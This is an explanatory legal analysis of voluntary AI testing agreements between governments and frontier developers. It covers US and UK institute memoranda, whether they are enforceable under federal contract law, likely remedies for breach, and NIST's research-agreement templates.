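# The legal character of voluntary testing agreements between governments and AI developers

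## What are these testing agreements, and who has signed them?

A testing agreement is an arrangement under which an AI developer gives a government body access to a model so that officials can evaluate it. The developers involved are frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments do most of this work through small specialist institutes. The American one (the US institute) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. The British one, the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Much of both institutes' work is pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its public release.

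Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. No rule makes a frontier developer wait for either institute before releasing a model, the way a drug company must wait for a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine. Testing requires the developer's consent, so the exact terms of that consent matter a great deal.

Most of these agreements are unpublished, so it is often hard to find out what they say or who has signed them. For the American ones, the public relies on press notices and remarks by spokespeople. These come from people with an interest in how the agreements look, and they can leave out the clauses a lawyer would want to read first.

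### What each side gets

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. Access before release is the valuable part because only the developer can grant it, whereas anyone can pay to test most released models.

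Testers also get versions of a model that the public never sees. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a pathogen. A tester who gets only refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agency wrote that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also reported that more than 40 evaluations had been completed, some on unreleased advanced models.

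A developer that signs with the US institute should expect other parts of government to see the model too. NIST wrote that evaluators from across government may take part in the testing and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. It also wrote that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Third, a tester may receive technical information, which is harder to define than access to a model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new "technical information sharing programme" with the UK institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is more specific about what the company is to exchange, which is information on frontier capabilities and their effects, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The company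 is also to give the UK institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The two sides did not define that phrase, which could mean an early login or something much closer to the model's internals.

In return, the developer gets findings from the tests. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the US institute, in partnership with the UK institute, had worked with the two developers to identify security issues in their systems, and that both companies had published accounts of concrete security improvements they made as a result.

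The developer also gets expertise that it may not have in-house. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as saying that under the company's agreements the two sides would work together on testing its most advanced models, checking how well their safeguards hold up, and reducing risks to national security and the public. Classified testing presumably helps here as well, since government specialists know things about weapons and hostile hackers that they cannot discuss outside a classified setting, though NIST has not spelled this out.

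The agreements do not seem to involve payment. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind rules out any financial commitment, and neither of NIST's two announcements mentions a fee. The announcements also do not mention a duty to fix what the testers find, and in May 2026 NIST used the phrase "voluntary product improvements".

### The institutes and their changes of name

The US institute has had three names in about three years, and documents use different ones depending on their date. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 (the date in NIST's list of the institute's news), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence",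 according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By early November the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is this administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the institute tests only systems smarter than people.

The 2025 change altered the institute's stated purpose more than its method. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and told the institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to "establish voluntary agreements" with private developers and to lead unclassified evaluations. The institute's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing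 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats that instruction almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Through both changes of name, the institute has obtained models by asking developers for them.

The Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

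The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in the same round of announcements as a memorandum with Anthropic, as ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported. The institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator.

### Four legal forms

People tend to call all of these arrangements "agreements" or "deals", which hides real differences in what the parties signed.

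A **memorandum of understanding** (MOU) is a signed statement of how two parties intend to cooperate. The label does little to determine whether the document is a contract. That depends on its content and what the parties intended, and American and English law apply different tests. Government agencies also sign memoranda with each other. The US institute has one with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, for evaluating AI before agencies buy it. Companies sometimes say how they interpret their own memoranda, as OpenAI did when it described its British one as a set of "non-binding commitments to explore" kinds of cooperation.

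A **cooperative research and development agreement** (CRADA) is a more formal instrument that federal laboratories can sign with outside parties for joint research under a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The US institute signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data without exposing it. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate an AI system while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential. OpenMined is not a frontier developer, so the agreement covers research about testing and does not provide access to a frontier model. NIST also requires a CRADA from every organisation it selects for its AI consortium, a research group open to companies and others that can contribute expertise, data or models.

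Beneath a memorandum there may be a **confidentiality or access agreement** that sets the practical terms. It would typically cover who may use the model, on what systems, and what the testers may pass on. These agreements are rarely made public, but the memoranda allow for them. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind, for instance, forbids the parties to process personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement. The two also have a second memorandum below the departmental one, which UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced as a research agreement covering shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The announcement also referred to two years of existing collaboration, including model testing. Some earlier arrangement must have governed that testing, but the announcement does not indicate what form it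 took.

The last form is a **public pledge**, which involves no agreement with a tester. In July 2023, seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House meant to ensure their AI products were safe before release, as reported in the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). NIST later presented the 2024 memoranda as building on those commitments, so a pledge can lead to testing, but it does not itself give any institute access to a company's models.

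*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the six signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the Accord as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. By early December, the signers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Because the companies hire these auditors, their role differs from that of a government institute that tests a company's model.

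### The main agreements

The list also includes two other published texts, both memoranda with Anthropic. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is the earliest of the three British memoranda, and the Australian Government (2026) has a similar one. The table gives the date of signature where the parties have stated it, and otherwise the date of announcement or publication.

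| Date | Parties | Form | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 (announced) | US institute with Anthropic, and separately with OpenAI | Memoranda of understanding, since renegotiated | No; NIST issued a notice |
| 13 February 2025 (signed) | DSIT and Anthropic | Memorandum of understanding | Yes |
| 21 July 2025 (published) | DSIT and OpenAI | Memorandum of understanding | Yes |
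| 11 December 2025 (published) | DSIT and Google DeepMind | Memorandum of understanding, running for 36 months | Yes |
| December 2025 (announced) | UK institute and Google DeepMind | Research memorandum | No; UK AISI issued a summary |
| 1 April 2026 (signed) | Australian Government and Anthropic | Memorandum of understanding | Yes |
| 5 May 2026 (announced) | US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements"; form not stated | No; NIST issued a notice |

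The type of agreement in the last row is not entirely clear. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda but called the three new ones only "agreements", so they might be memoranda, CRADAs or something else. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the older partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Those two are therefore still memoranda, but their terms differ from the 2024 terms in some undisclosed way.

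As the right-hand column shows, most of the published texts are not the ones under which testing takes place. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic is largely about public services and economic growth, and refers to the company's existing partnership with the UK institute. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI refers to expanding an existing partnership. Australia's provides for technical exchanges with that country's AI Safety Institute but does not promise access to a model. Of the four published memoranda, only Google DeepMind's provides, in half a sentence, for the developer to give a tester access to frontier models.

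Meta is missing from the table. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing the company to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times story citing four people. The headline of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggested that Meta would sign soon. No announcement of a signing appears to have followed, although Meta did sign the September accord.

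The 2026 framework, a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, is also absent. The White House completed it in August 2026 and had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Binding, enforceable and voluntary

A voluntary agreement can be binding, though arguments about these testing agreements often treat the two terms as opposites. An agreement is voluntary if the parties were free not to make it, and binding if making it gives them a duty to do what they promised. It is enforceable if something can be done about a breach, which usually means that a court will order performance or award compensation.

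Suppose someone in England borrows £500 from a colleague. The loan is voluntary because nobody made them borrow, but it is still binding because they owe the money. If the colleague sues more than six years after repayment falls due, the borrower can rely on the time limit and the court will dismiss the claim. The debt still exists, but the colleague can no longer enforce it.

Almost every contract is voluntary in the sense that the parties choose whether to sign it. The instruction to the US institute to make "voluntary agreements" therefore does not settle whether a developer that signs one takes on a legal duty. The British drafters addressed that question separately, describing their memoranda as not legally binding as well as voluntary.

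A duty can also be moral rather than legal. The phrase "morally binding" in Duball's headline on the September accord fits a promise that the signers ought to keep but no court will enforce. Explaining what would hold the companies to it, Trump said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

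Freedom to refuse is also a matter of degree. Meta had no legal duty to submit its models in June 2026, but the White House was pressing it to volunteer, so it was somewhat less free to refuse than a company under no such pressure.

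## Is a memorandum with the US government an enforceable contract?

In 2003 the city of Anchorage, Alaska, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Maritime Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation, about expanding the city's port. The work went badly and Anchorage sued. In July 2026 the federal government agreed to pay $180 million to end the case, according to the Justice Department's *United States to Pay $180 Million to Municipality of Anchorage, Alaska* (2026). Parties settle for many reasons, but by then there was already a ruling on the documents. The judges in the Federal Circuit's *Anchorage v. United States* (2024) had treated the 2003 memorandum, and a second one from 2011, as contracts. (The Federal Circuit is the appeals court for most contract claims against the US government.)

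A memorandum can be an enforceable contract, whatever its title. In *Total Medical Management, Inc. v. United States* (1997), the Federal Circuit rejected the government's argument that certain Army memoranda could not be contracts because the rules behind them never used the word "contract". The court cited an earlier decision that a National Science Foundation "research grant" was a binding contract.

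Some signed agreements with the government fall outside contract law. In *Judd v. United States* (2006), a man sued for breach of an agreement in which federal prosecutors had agreed not to prosecute him for a particular crime if he met certain conditions. The Federal Circuit held that this was not the kind of contract he could sue on. It quoted *Kania v. United States* (1981), where the court reasoned that when Congress allowed contract suits against the government, it mainly had in mind cases where the government "steps off the throne" and buys or sells as a private party would. It is hard to tell whether AI testing fits that description. Companies do buy similar testing from private firms, but the US institute tests models for reasons of national security and apparently without a fee.

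### The federal test

Contracts between private parties in the United States mostly fall under state law. For contracts with the federal government, courts apply a federal test, which *Total Medical* sets out. A valid contract needs four things:

1. Both sides meant to make a contract.
2. One side made an offer and the other accepted it, on terms definite enough for a court to recognise a breach and choose a remedy.
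3. Each side gave something in exchange for the other's promise, which lawyers call consideration.
4. The official who signed the agreement, or who later approved it, had actual authority, meaning the legal power to commit the government.

*Total Medical* arose from a Defense Department programme under which private health companies treated military families inside military hospitals. In another case from the same programme, a company called Trauma Service Group claimed that the department had to pay an x-ray technician's salary. The government replied that the partnership agreement was not a binding contract to pay it. The Court of Federal Claims (1995), which hears money claims against the United States, ruled for the government. It held that agreements of this type had no remedy for breach and no method for determining one, and did not clearly show that the government intended to be bound.

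The company appealed to the Federal Circuit in *Trauma Service Group, Ltd. v. United States* (1997). Meanwhile, government lawyers made the trial court's argument in *Total Medical*, but the judges did not accept it. They found that the duties were clear enough and that the exchange was sufficient consideration. The provider in that case had to offer discounted care, and the Army hospital at Fort Knox had to provide free space and support staff and encourage families to use the service. The Federal Circuit also thought that, even without a remedy clause, damages or an order to perform "would flow naturally from a breach".

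Total Medical Management still lost, because it wanted payment at a higher rate than the department's regulations allowed and no official had the power to promise more. The judges therefore held the memoranda void from the start, and the company lost the $57,197.50 the trial court had awarded it.

The rule on authority is older and can be harsh. In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that the official has exceeded their authority. Idaho farmers had told a local committee, acting for a government insurer, that they were replanting 400 acres of failed winter wheat with spring wheat. The committee told them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought then destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because a published regulation excluded replanted land. The Court accepted that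 the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but still ruled against them. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that farmers could not realistically keep up with the official register of regulations.

The rule that applied to those farmers also applies to AI developers. A developer cannot assume that an official has the authority to bind the government because that official is senior.

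### Vague promises and free exits

The Anchorage case is the most useful one for understanding testing agreements because the judges reached opposite results on two promises between the same parties. The trial judge had awarded the city about $367 million, mostly because he read the 2003 memorandum as a promise to deliver a port free of defects. The Federal Circuit found no such promise. The memorandum did not specify what the agency would build, or its location, size, deadline or price. It also let either side leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, and the judges reasoned that an agency with that freedom could not have promised a finished port.

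The city had more success with the 2011 memorandum, under which the agency was to "coordinate and cooperate" with it over contractors' claims. The agency settled some of those claims without consulting the city at all, which clearly was not coordination, even though the word is vague. The judges called this a breach and upheld an award of $11,279,059, the amount the agency had paid in the settlement.

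Some frameworks commit the parties to even less than the 2003 memorandum did. The US Forest Service had a standing agreement with a company to supply vehicles. The service did not guarantee any orders, and the company had to supply a vehicle only if it was willing and able. In *Crewzers v. United States* (2013), the Court of Federal Claims said that such an agreement was not a binding contract because neither side had committed itself to anything.

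### Cooperative agreements

Agencies often use a cooperative agreement when they want to support somebody else's work and take part in it themselves. Courts have disagreed on whether these agreements carry consideration or a right to damages. After Hurricane Katrina, St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana had a cooperative agreement with a federal conservation agency to clear debris. In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States* (2017), Judge Edward Damich of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the parish's claim because debris removal gave the federal government no direct benefit, so there was no consideration, and because the agreement did not contemplate money damages. The law firm Wiley warned recipients in an alert, *Court of Federal Claims Finds No Jurisdiction to Hear Cooperative Agreement Breach*, that many agencies have no procedure for resolving disputes over such agreements, which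 could leave recipients with no forum for their claims.

The same judge heard *Anchorage, A Municipal Corporation v. United States* in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government again argued that the memoranda were cooperative agreements with no right to damages. In 2020 he decided that contract formation and consideration depended on disputed facts and needed a trial. After the trial he ruled for the city. The government can still cite *St. Bernard*, but one trial judge's decision does not bind the others.

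The government's position on whether its agreements are contracts changes with the case. In *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in February in a suit by the State of Illinois, government lawyers argued that grant agreements are contracts with the United States, enforceable through money damages. This helped the government because it would send the dispute to a court that can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. If a developer sued over a testing agreement, the government would probably call it a contract or deny that it is one, depending on which position would deny the developer the more useful remedy.

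### Do the testing agreements pass?

NIST has declined to share the memoranda, so the evidence for each part of the test has to come from the agency's two notices and a few public remarks.

The argument that the parties intended to form a contract starts with their conduct. They negotiated and signed documents, then negotiated again when the Commerce Department's priorities changed, which would be a lot of effort for documents that bound nobody. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in 2024 that the company had "reached an agreement" for pre-release testing of its future models, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Developers also hand over models with their safeguards removed. A company's lawyers would be unlikely to allow that based on a mere statement of intentions, so at least the confidentiality terms are probably meant to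 bind.

The case against enforceability rests on NIST's wording. In 2024 NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to models, and that the institute "plans to provide feedback". People who have made firm promises do not usually describe them this way, though a press officer may have softened the language of the memoranda.

Definiteness looks like the weakest part of the case for enforceability. The 2024 notice refers to "major new models" without defining "major" or "access", or specifying how long before release the access must begin. The notice is a summary, and the memoranda may define all of this. But the 2026 notice suggests otherwise, since NIST wrote that the new agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to respond to advances in AI. Flexibility is sensible when nobody knows what future models will need, but it also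 makes a breach harder to prove. If either side can leave at short notice, the argument that defeated the larger Anchorage claim also applies.

The case for an enforceable contract is fairly strong on the element of consideration. The exchange need not involve money, as the free hospital space in *Total Medical* showed. Here the developer gives access and the institute gives expert findings. The government also benefits directly, unlike in *St. Bernard*, because NIST lists a clear understanding of AI capabilities among the purposes of the 2026 agreements. But both sides must have promised something, so the institute's claim against a developer weakens as its own obligations become looser. If the institute only "plans" to provide feedback and may decide not to test a model at all, a developer could reply that it received no promise in exchange for its own.

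Someone in the Commerce Department probably has the authority to make such a contract. A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 272, lets the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, enter into contracts to further the agency's purposes. It is harder to determine whether the person who signed the memorandum had been delegated that power.

A court could assess a memorandum clause by clause, as the Anchorage judges did, and enforce a confidentiality clause while treating the access clause as a statement of hope. On the public evidence, this seems the most likely outcome for the 2024 memoranda, but it is a guess about texts that the two sides have since replaced.

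### The missing facts

A disclaimer would matter most. If the memoranda include a statement, like the British one, that they are not legally binding, they fail the first step of the test for an enforceable contract. A clause stating only that no one has to spend money would make it harder to get damages from the government, but it would leave a developer's promise of access in place.

The statute under which the institute signed is also evidence of whether the memorandum is binding. Parties have litigated a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) as an ordinary government contract, as in the Court of Federal Claims' *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. United States* (2008), so signing under the CRADA statute would support treating the memorandum as a contract. Citing NIST's power to make contracts would also support this, while citing only the institute's general mission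 to work with industry would suggest that the memorandum is not binding.

Enforceability also depends on who signed and under what delegation of authority. The 2024 notice quotes Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, and the 2026 notice quotes Chris Fall, but neither names a signatory. Axios reported in May 2026 that Fall had only recently become director, after his predecessor was reportedly pushed out within four days. With so much turnover, someone could have signed before receiving written authority to do so. That would not necessarily make the agreement unenforceable, since an official with the proper authority can approve it afterwards. In *Total Medical*, the hospital's memoranda met the authority requirement because the programme's designated approver had accepted them.

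### Where each side would sue

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. For contracts, that consent comes from the Tucker Act, which lets people bring claims based on "any express or implied contract with the United States" in the Court of Federal Claims. That court is the only option for contract claims of more than $10,000, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Dallas County, Texas v. Kennedy* (2026). For the court to have jurisdiction, a company only has to allege a valid contract. The court decides later in the case whether one exists.

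The court can then generally award only money. According to Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims*, the Tucker Act does not usually authorise it to order an agency to do anything, though there are some exceptions. The Federal Circuit's *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. United States* (2026) explains that damages compensate for a loss, while specific relief gives the claimant the very thing it was owed. If the government cancels a grant, for example, the court can award damages but cannot order the government to keep funding it, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog.

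The Administrative Procedure Act lets a developer seek an order from an ordinary federal court, rather than money damages, unless another statute implicitly forbids that relief. Courts have held that the Tucker Act implicitly forbids it for contract claims.

This area of law is changing quickly. JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 6–4 that the Environmental Protection Agency had likely acted unlawfully in terminating billions of dollars in clean-energy grants. The dispute was largely about whether the recipients had to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The court put its judgment on hold so that the agency could ask the Supreme Court to intervene. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* points out that the decision is only a page long and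 leaves a good deal unsettled.

Even a lasting win for the grant recipients might not help an AI developer much. Klass (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Contract Law Scholar Gregory Klass*, supported the recipients by arguing that the law requires the orders they wanted when officials use a power without following the statutes that grant it, and that these orders are not contract remedies. A developer whose only grievance is a broken memorandum has no such statute to cite, because no law requires the institute to test its model.

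The government could not sue a developer in the Court of Federal Claims, because only the United States can be a defendant there, as Dorsey's *Contract and Grant Terminations* (2025) notes. It could sue in the ordinary federal trial courts, which 28 U.S.C. 1345 opens to civil suits by the United States. Those courts can order specific performance, which requires the losing side to do what it promised, when money would be an inadequate substitute. If the testing agreements are contracts, the government could therefore ask a judge to make a developer hand over a model, even though a developer could not get a judge to make the government test one.

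### A model released without the promised test

Suppose a developer signs a memorandum containing the sentence "The company will provide the institute with access to each major new model before its public release." A year later, it releases its new flagship model without giving the institute access.

"Will provide" is the language of a promise, so if the memorandum has no disclaimer, the government has a reasonable argument that the developer made a promise. That argument would be much weaker if the wording were "intends to provide".

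The developer's lawyers would then attack the wording, and might argue that "major" and "access" are too vague to enforce. That would be a good argument if the dispute were about a small update, or a launch for which the institute received a login the evening before. It is a poor one if the developer released a flagship model and gave no access at all, for the same reason that the Maritime Administration lost on its duty to coordinate. The exit clause might help the developer more. If the developer could leave at any moment without notice, its promise was arguably empty. If it had to give 90 days' notice and gave none, the government could answer that the promise still applied on release day. The Anchorage judges thought a right to leave was inconsistent with a promise to complete a port, which takes years, but that right is easier to reconcile with a promise to give access, which a company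 can keep in an afternoon.

So the government might well prove a breach, but its recoverable loss could be small. For example, the institute might spend $200,000 (an invented figure, like the one below) on staff time and computing to prepare for the test. Most of that work would still be usable on the released model, so perhaps $40,000 would be wasted. The government could claim the wasted part as reliance damages, which put the injured side back where it was before the promise. The Federal Circuit classified the $11.3 million in the Anchorage case as reliance damages.

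The institute lost an early look at the model, which has no obvious monetary value. The government would also struggle to recover damages for harm the model later caused, because it would need to show that the test would have found the danger and that the finding would have changed the release. Neither NIST notice mentions a duty to fix problems or delay a launch, so the developer could argue that it would have released the same model on the same day.

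A court order would be worth more than $40,000, but once the model is public, no judge can order a test before its release. The government could ask for access to a version with reduced safeguards, if the memorandum covers one, since only the developer can supply it. It could also ask for an order covering future models. The developer could then give notice under the exit clause, leaving little to enforce.

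The government's best chance would be to sue before the launch, if it learned of the plan in time, and ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the full case is heard. In *Dallas County* the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia listed what a claimant must show: likely success, likely irreparable harm, a balance of hardships in its favour, and a public interest in the order. The harm must be "both certain and great", and the court treated the county's nine-month delay in suing as a point against it. The government would have to show that the harm was certain, even though the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model would cause any. It could argue that losing the chance to test the model before launch is itself the harm, because nobody can recreate that chance afterwards. A judge might accept this argument for a model with strong signs of dangerous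 ability, but would probably be more sceptical about a routine release.

### A test that comes too late

In the reverse case, the developer grants access on 1 March, and the institute has agreed to return its findings within three weeks. Its staff are busy with another company's model and do not begin until April. The developer delays its launch until May and claims $20 million in lost sales.

The developer would have to bring this claim in the Court of Federal Claims, and would be relying on a weaker promise than the government had in the first example. According to the public description of the 2024 memoranda, the institute plans to give feedback, with no deadline. The developer would need a clause that set a deadline, signed by an official with the authority to commit the institute to it. Government lawyers could also cite *St. Bernard* to argue that a research partnership with no payment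 terms was never meant to allow money damages. *Total Medical* gives the developer a decent answer, since the judges there did not treat the lack of a remedy clause as an obstacle.

Even with a firm deadline, the lost sales would be hard to recover. No rule made the developer wait for the findings, so the government would argue that the developer chose to delay. Lost sales would be easier to recover if the memorandum required the developer to hold the model until the institute reported, because the delay would then follow directly from the breach. Otherwise, the developer might recover what it spent on the failed test, such as the engineers' time and the cost of running a special version of the model. It could not get an order requiring the institute to finish the work.

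## What does a binding NIST research agreement contain?

The closest public text to an AI testing contract is probably the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) template that NIST published in December 2023 for members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The consortium brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST (2026).

Pre-release testing takes place under NIST's agreements with individual developers, not under this template. Clause 4.6 of the template leaves national-security testing of specific models to a separate agreement. NIST has kept that separation since it renamed and expanded the consortium in May 2026. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that any national-security research will take place in separate groups with extra security requirements, and that NIST alone will choose their members.

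The template still shows what NIST will promise an AI company in a document that both sides treat as binding. NIST published its *AI Consortium FAQs* in July 2026 to accompany amendments for existing members, and told them that whoever signs must have the authority to "legally bind the organization". Under the amendments, members may describe their membership only with a fixed statement, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Other clauses may have changed too, so the 2023 wording is a better guide to NIST's usual terms than to members' current obligations.

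Two other NIST texts give more detail. The agency's general template, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), uses the same key phrases. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is closer to testing in subject, though it is not a CRADA. It covers AI systems that outsiders submit to ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme for exploratory research. ARIA's scenarios include a meal planner and a chatbot that must avoid spoiling television plots.

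### What the statute allows

Congress authorised CRADAs in 1986. A 1980 law already required federal laboratories to transfer technology to industry, but many of them thought they lacked clear authority for joint projects, as Judge Francis Allegra explains in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008).

The statute governing cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), 15 U.S.C. 3710a, lets an agency permit the director of a federal laboratory to sign them with companies, universities, non-profits and others. Both sides can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money. A developer could therefore pay for NIST's work on a test, but NIST could not pay the developer for the computing time. NIST could use the developer's payment to hire extra staff.

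The work must be "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. A joint project on how to measure a model's hacking ability fits easily. A routine check of every new model before launch fits less obviously, though NIST could argue that each test also improves its methods.

The definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts, so an agency cannot use one to buy things. It also excludes cooperative agreements, the kind at issue in the *St. Bernard* case about hurricane debris. A government lawyer using that decision against a CRADA partner would first have to explain why it applies to CRADAs, which Congress put in a different category.

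The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject a CRADA or require changes, so the government may not have finally agreed when a laboratory director signs. The statute also gives the partner an option on an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make under the agreement. If NIST staff invented a better way to detect a model's hidden abilities while working with one developer, that developer might be able to stop competitors from using the method in that field. The government can require wider licensing only in exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need.

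### Promises to try

Under clause 3.2 of the consortium template, the parties promise only to make "reasonable efforts" in their research. NIST's staff would meet this obligation even if they spent six months designing an evaluation that turned out to be useless, but they would breach it if they never started. Most real disappointments fall between these two cases, and a breach would be hard to prove in them, for example when a project is given one junior researcher and runs a few months late.

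NIST's general template is even less strict about timing, describing the periods for each phase of the work as "only good faith guidelines". Under that wording, a developer would have very little basis for a complaint if its test results came back a month late.

The research plan, an appendix that the parties write for each project, determines what each side must try to do. A detailed plan can make a loose agreement much stricter. For example, the appendix to the ARIA agreement requires that the submitted system can always be reset to the same starting state, and that this state does not change during the programme. A company that quietly swapped in a newer model halfway through would be in breach, even if it had made reasonable efforts to comply. The general template also requires the company to certify that the information in the research plan is correct.

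### Promises about secrets and results

Clause 4.1 of the consortium template protects a member's proprietary information, and commits NIST to "best efforts" to keep it confidential. The general template uses the same phrase and shows how such a clause works:

- The company gives NIST only the secrets that the research plan requires, and marks them as proprietary.
- NIST uses them only for the purposes in the plan.
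- NIST does not pass them to anyone else without the company's written consent, unless freedom of information law or another law requires it.
- If someone requests the information, NIST promptly tells the company. NIST is not liable if it then consults the company and decides that it cannot lawfully withhold the material.

The ban on passing secrets to others is absolute, but "best efforts" sounds like another promise to try. After a leak, the company would rely on the ban, and the government would argue that it had taken proper care. Confidentiality is still probably the strictest promise NIST makes, because a court can usually establish who received a document and whether they were allowed to have it.

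Test results get weaker protection. Clauses 4.4 and 4.5 of the consortium template provide for the exchange of results and a 30-day review before publication. In the general template, both sides may use project data for their own purposes, and the purpose of the review is to identify secrets and unpatented inventions. A developer could ask NIST to remove a trade secret from the draft, but it could not veto a finding it disliked.

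The ARIA agreement gives the company even less control. NIST may publish anonymised logs of conversations with the system, along with its own analysis, and may share them with other companies in the programme. The company has no right of review. A frontier developer seems very unlikely to accept those terms for an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, so the unpublished testing agreements presumably limit publication and sharing more strictly.

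### Leaving

Under clause 6.2, either side can end the consortium agreement on 30 days' notice, with or without cause. Anchorage's 2003 memorandum requires 90 days. The general template also allows termination on 30 days' notice, and it lets NIST leave immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of its partner.

Some duties apply when the work ends. Clause 5.2 of the consortium template covers the return of material that members contributed. Under the general template, NIST returns or destroys a partner's material at the end unless both parties agree otherwise in writing. The ARIA agreement gives NIST 60 days after the project to delete the company's software and access credentials, but NIST may keep one secure copy to prove that it complied. If the company leaves early, NIST must stop using the system within 30 days of the notice but may keep using conversations it has already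 recorded.

The confidentiality article in the general template has no end date. A court would probably read it as continuing after the agreement ends, since a promise of secrecy that NIST could cancel with a month's notice would offer very little protection.

### Losses and disputes

The consortium template has an indemnity in clause 7.2 and a disclaimer of warranties in clause 7.3. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. In the general template, the company indemnifies the government. Suppose NIST's researchers develop a filter for dangerous requests, the developer builds it into a product, and an injured customer sues the government when the filter fails. The developer would have to cover the government's losses.

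The disclaimer means neither side guarantees the research or anything that comes out of it. A developer could not sue under the agreement merely because NIST's test missed a danger.

Under the general template, disputes go to the people who signed the agreement. If they cannot resolve a dispute, either side can terminate immediately. Government lawyers might argue that this makes termination the only remedy, but they could not argue this under the consortium template, which has no disputes article. "The laws of the United States" govern the general template, so the federal contract test applies to it.

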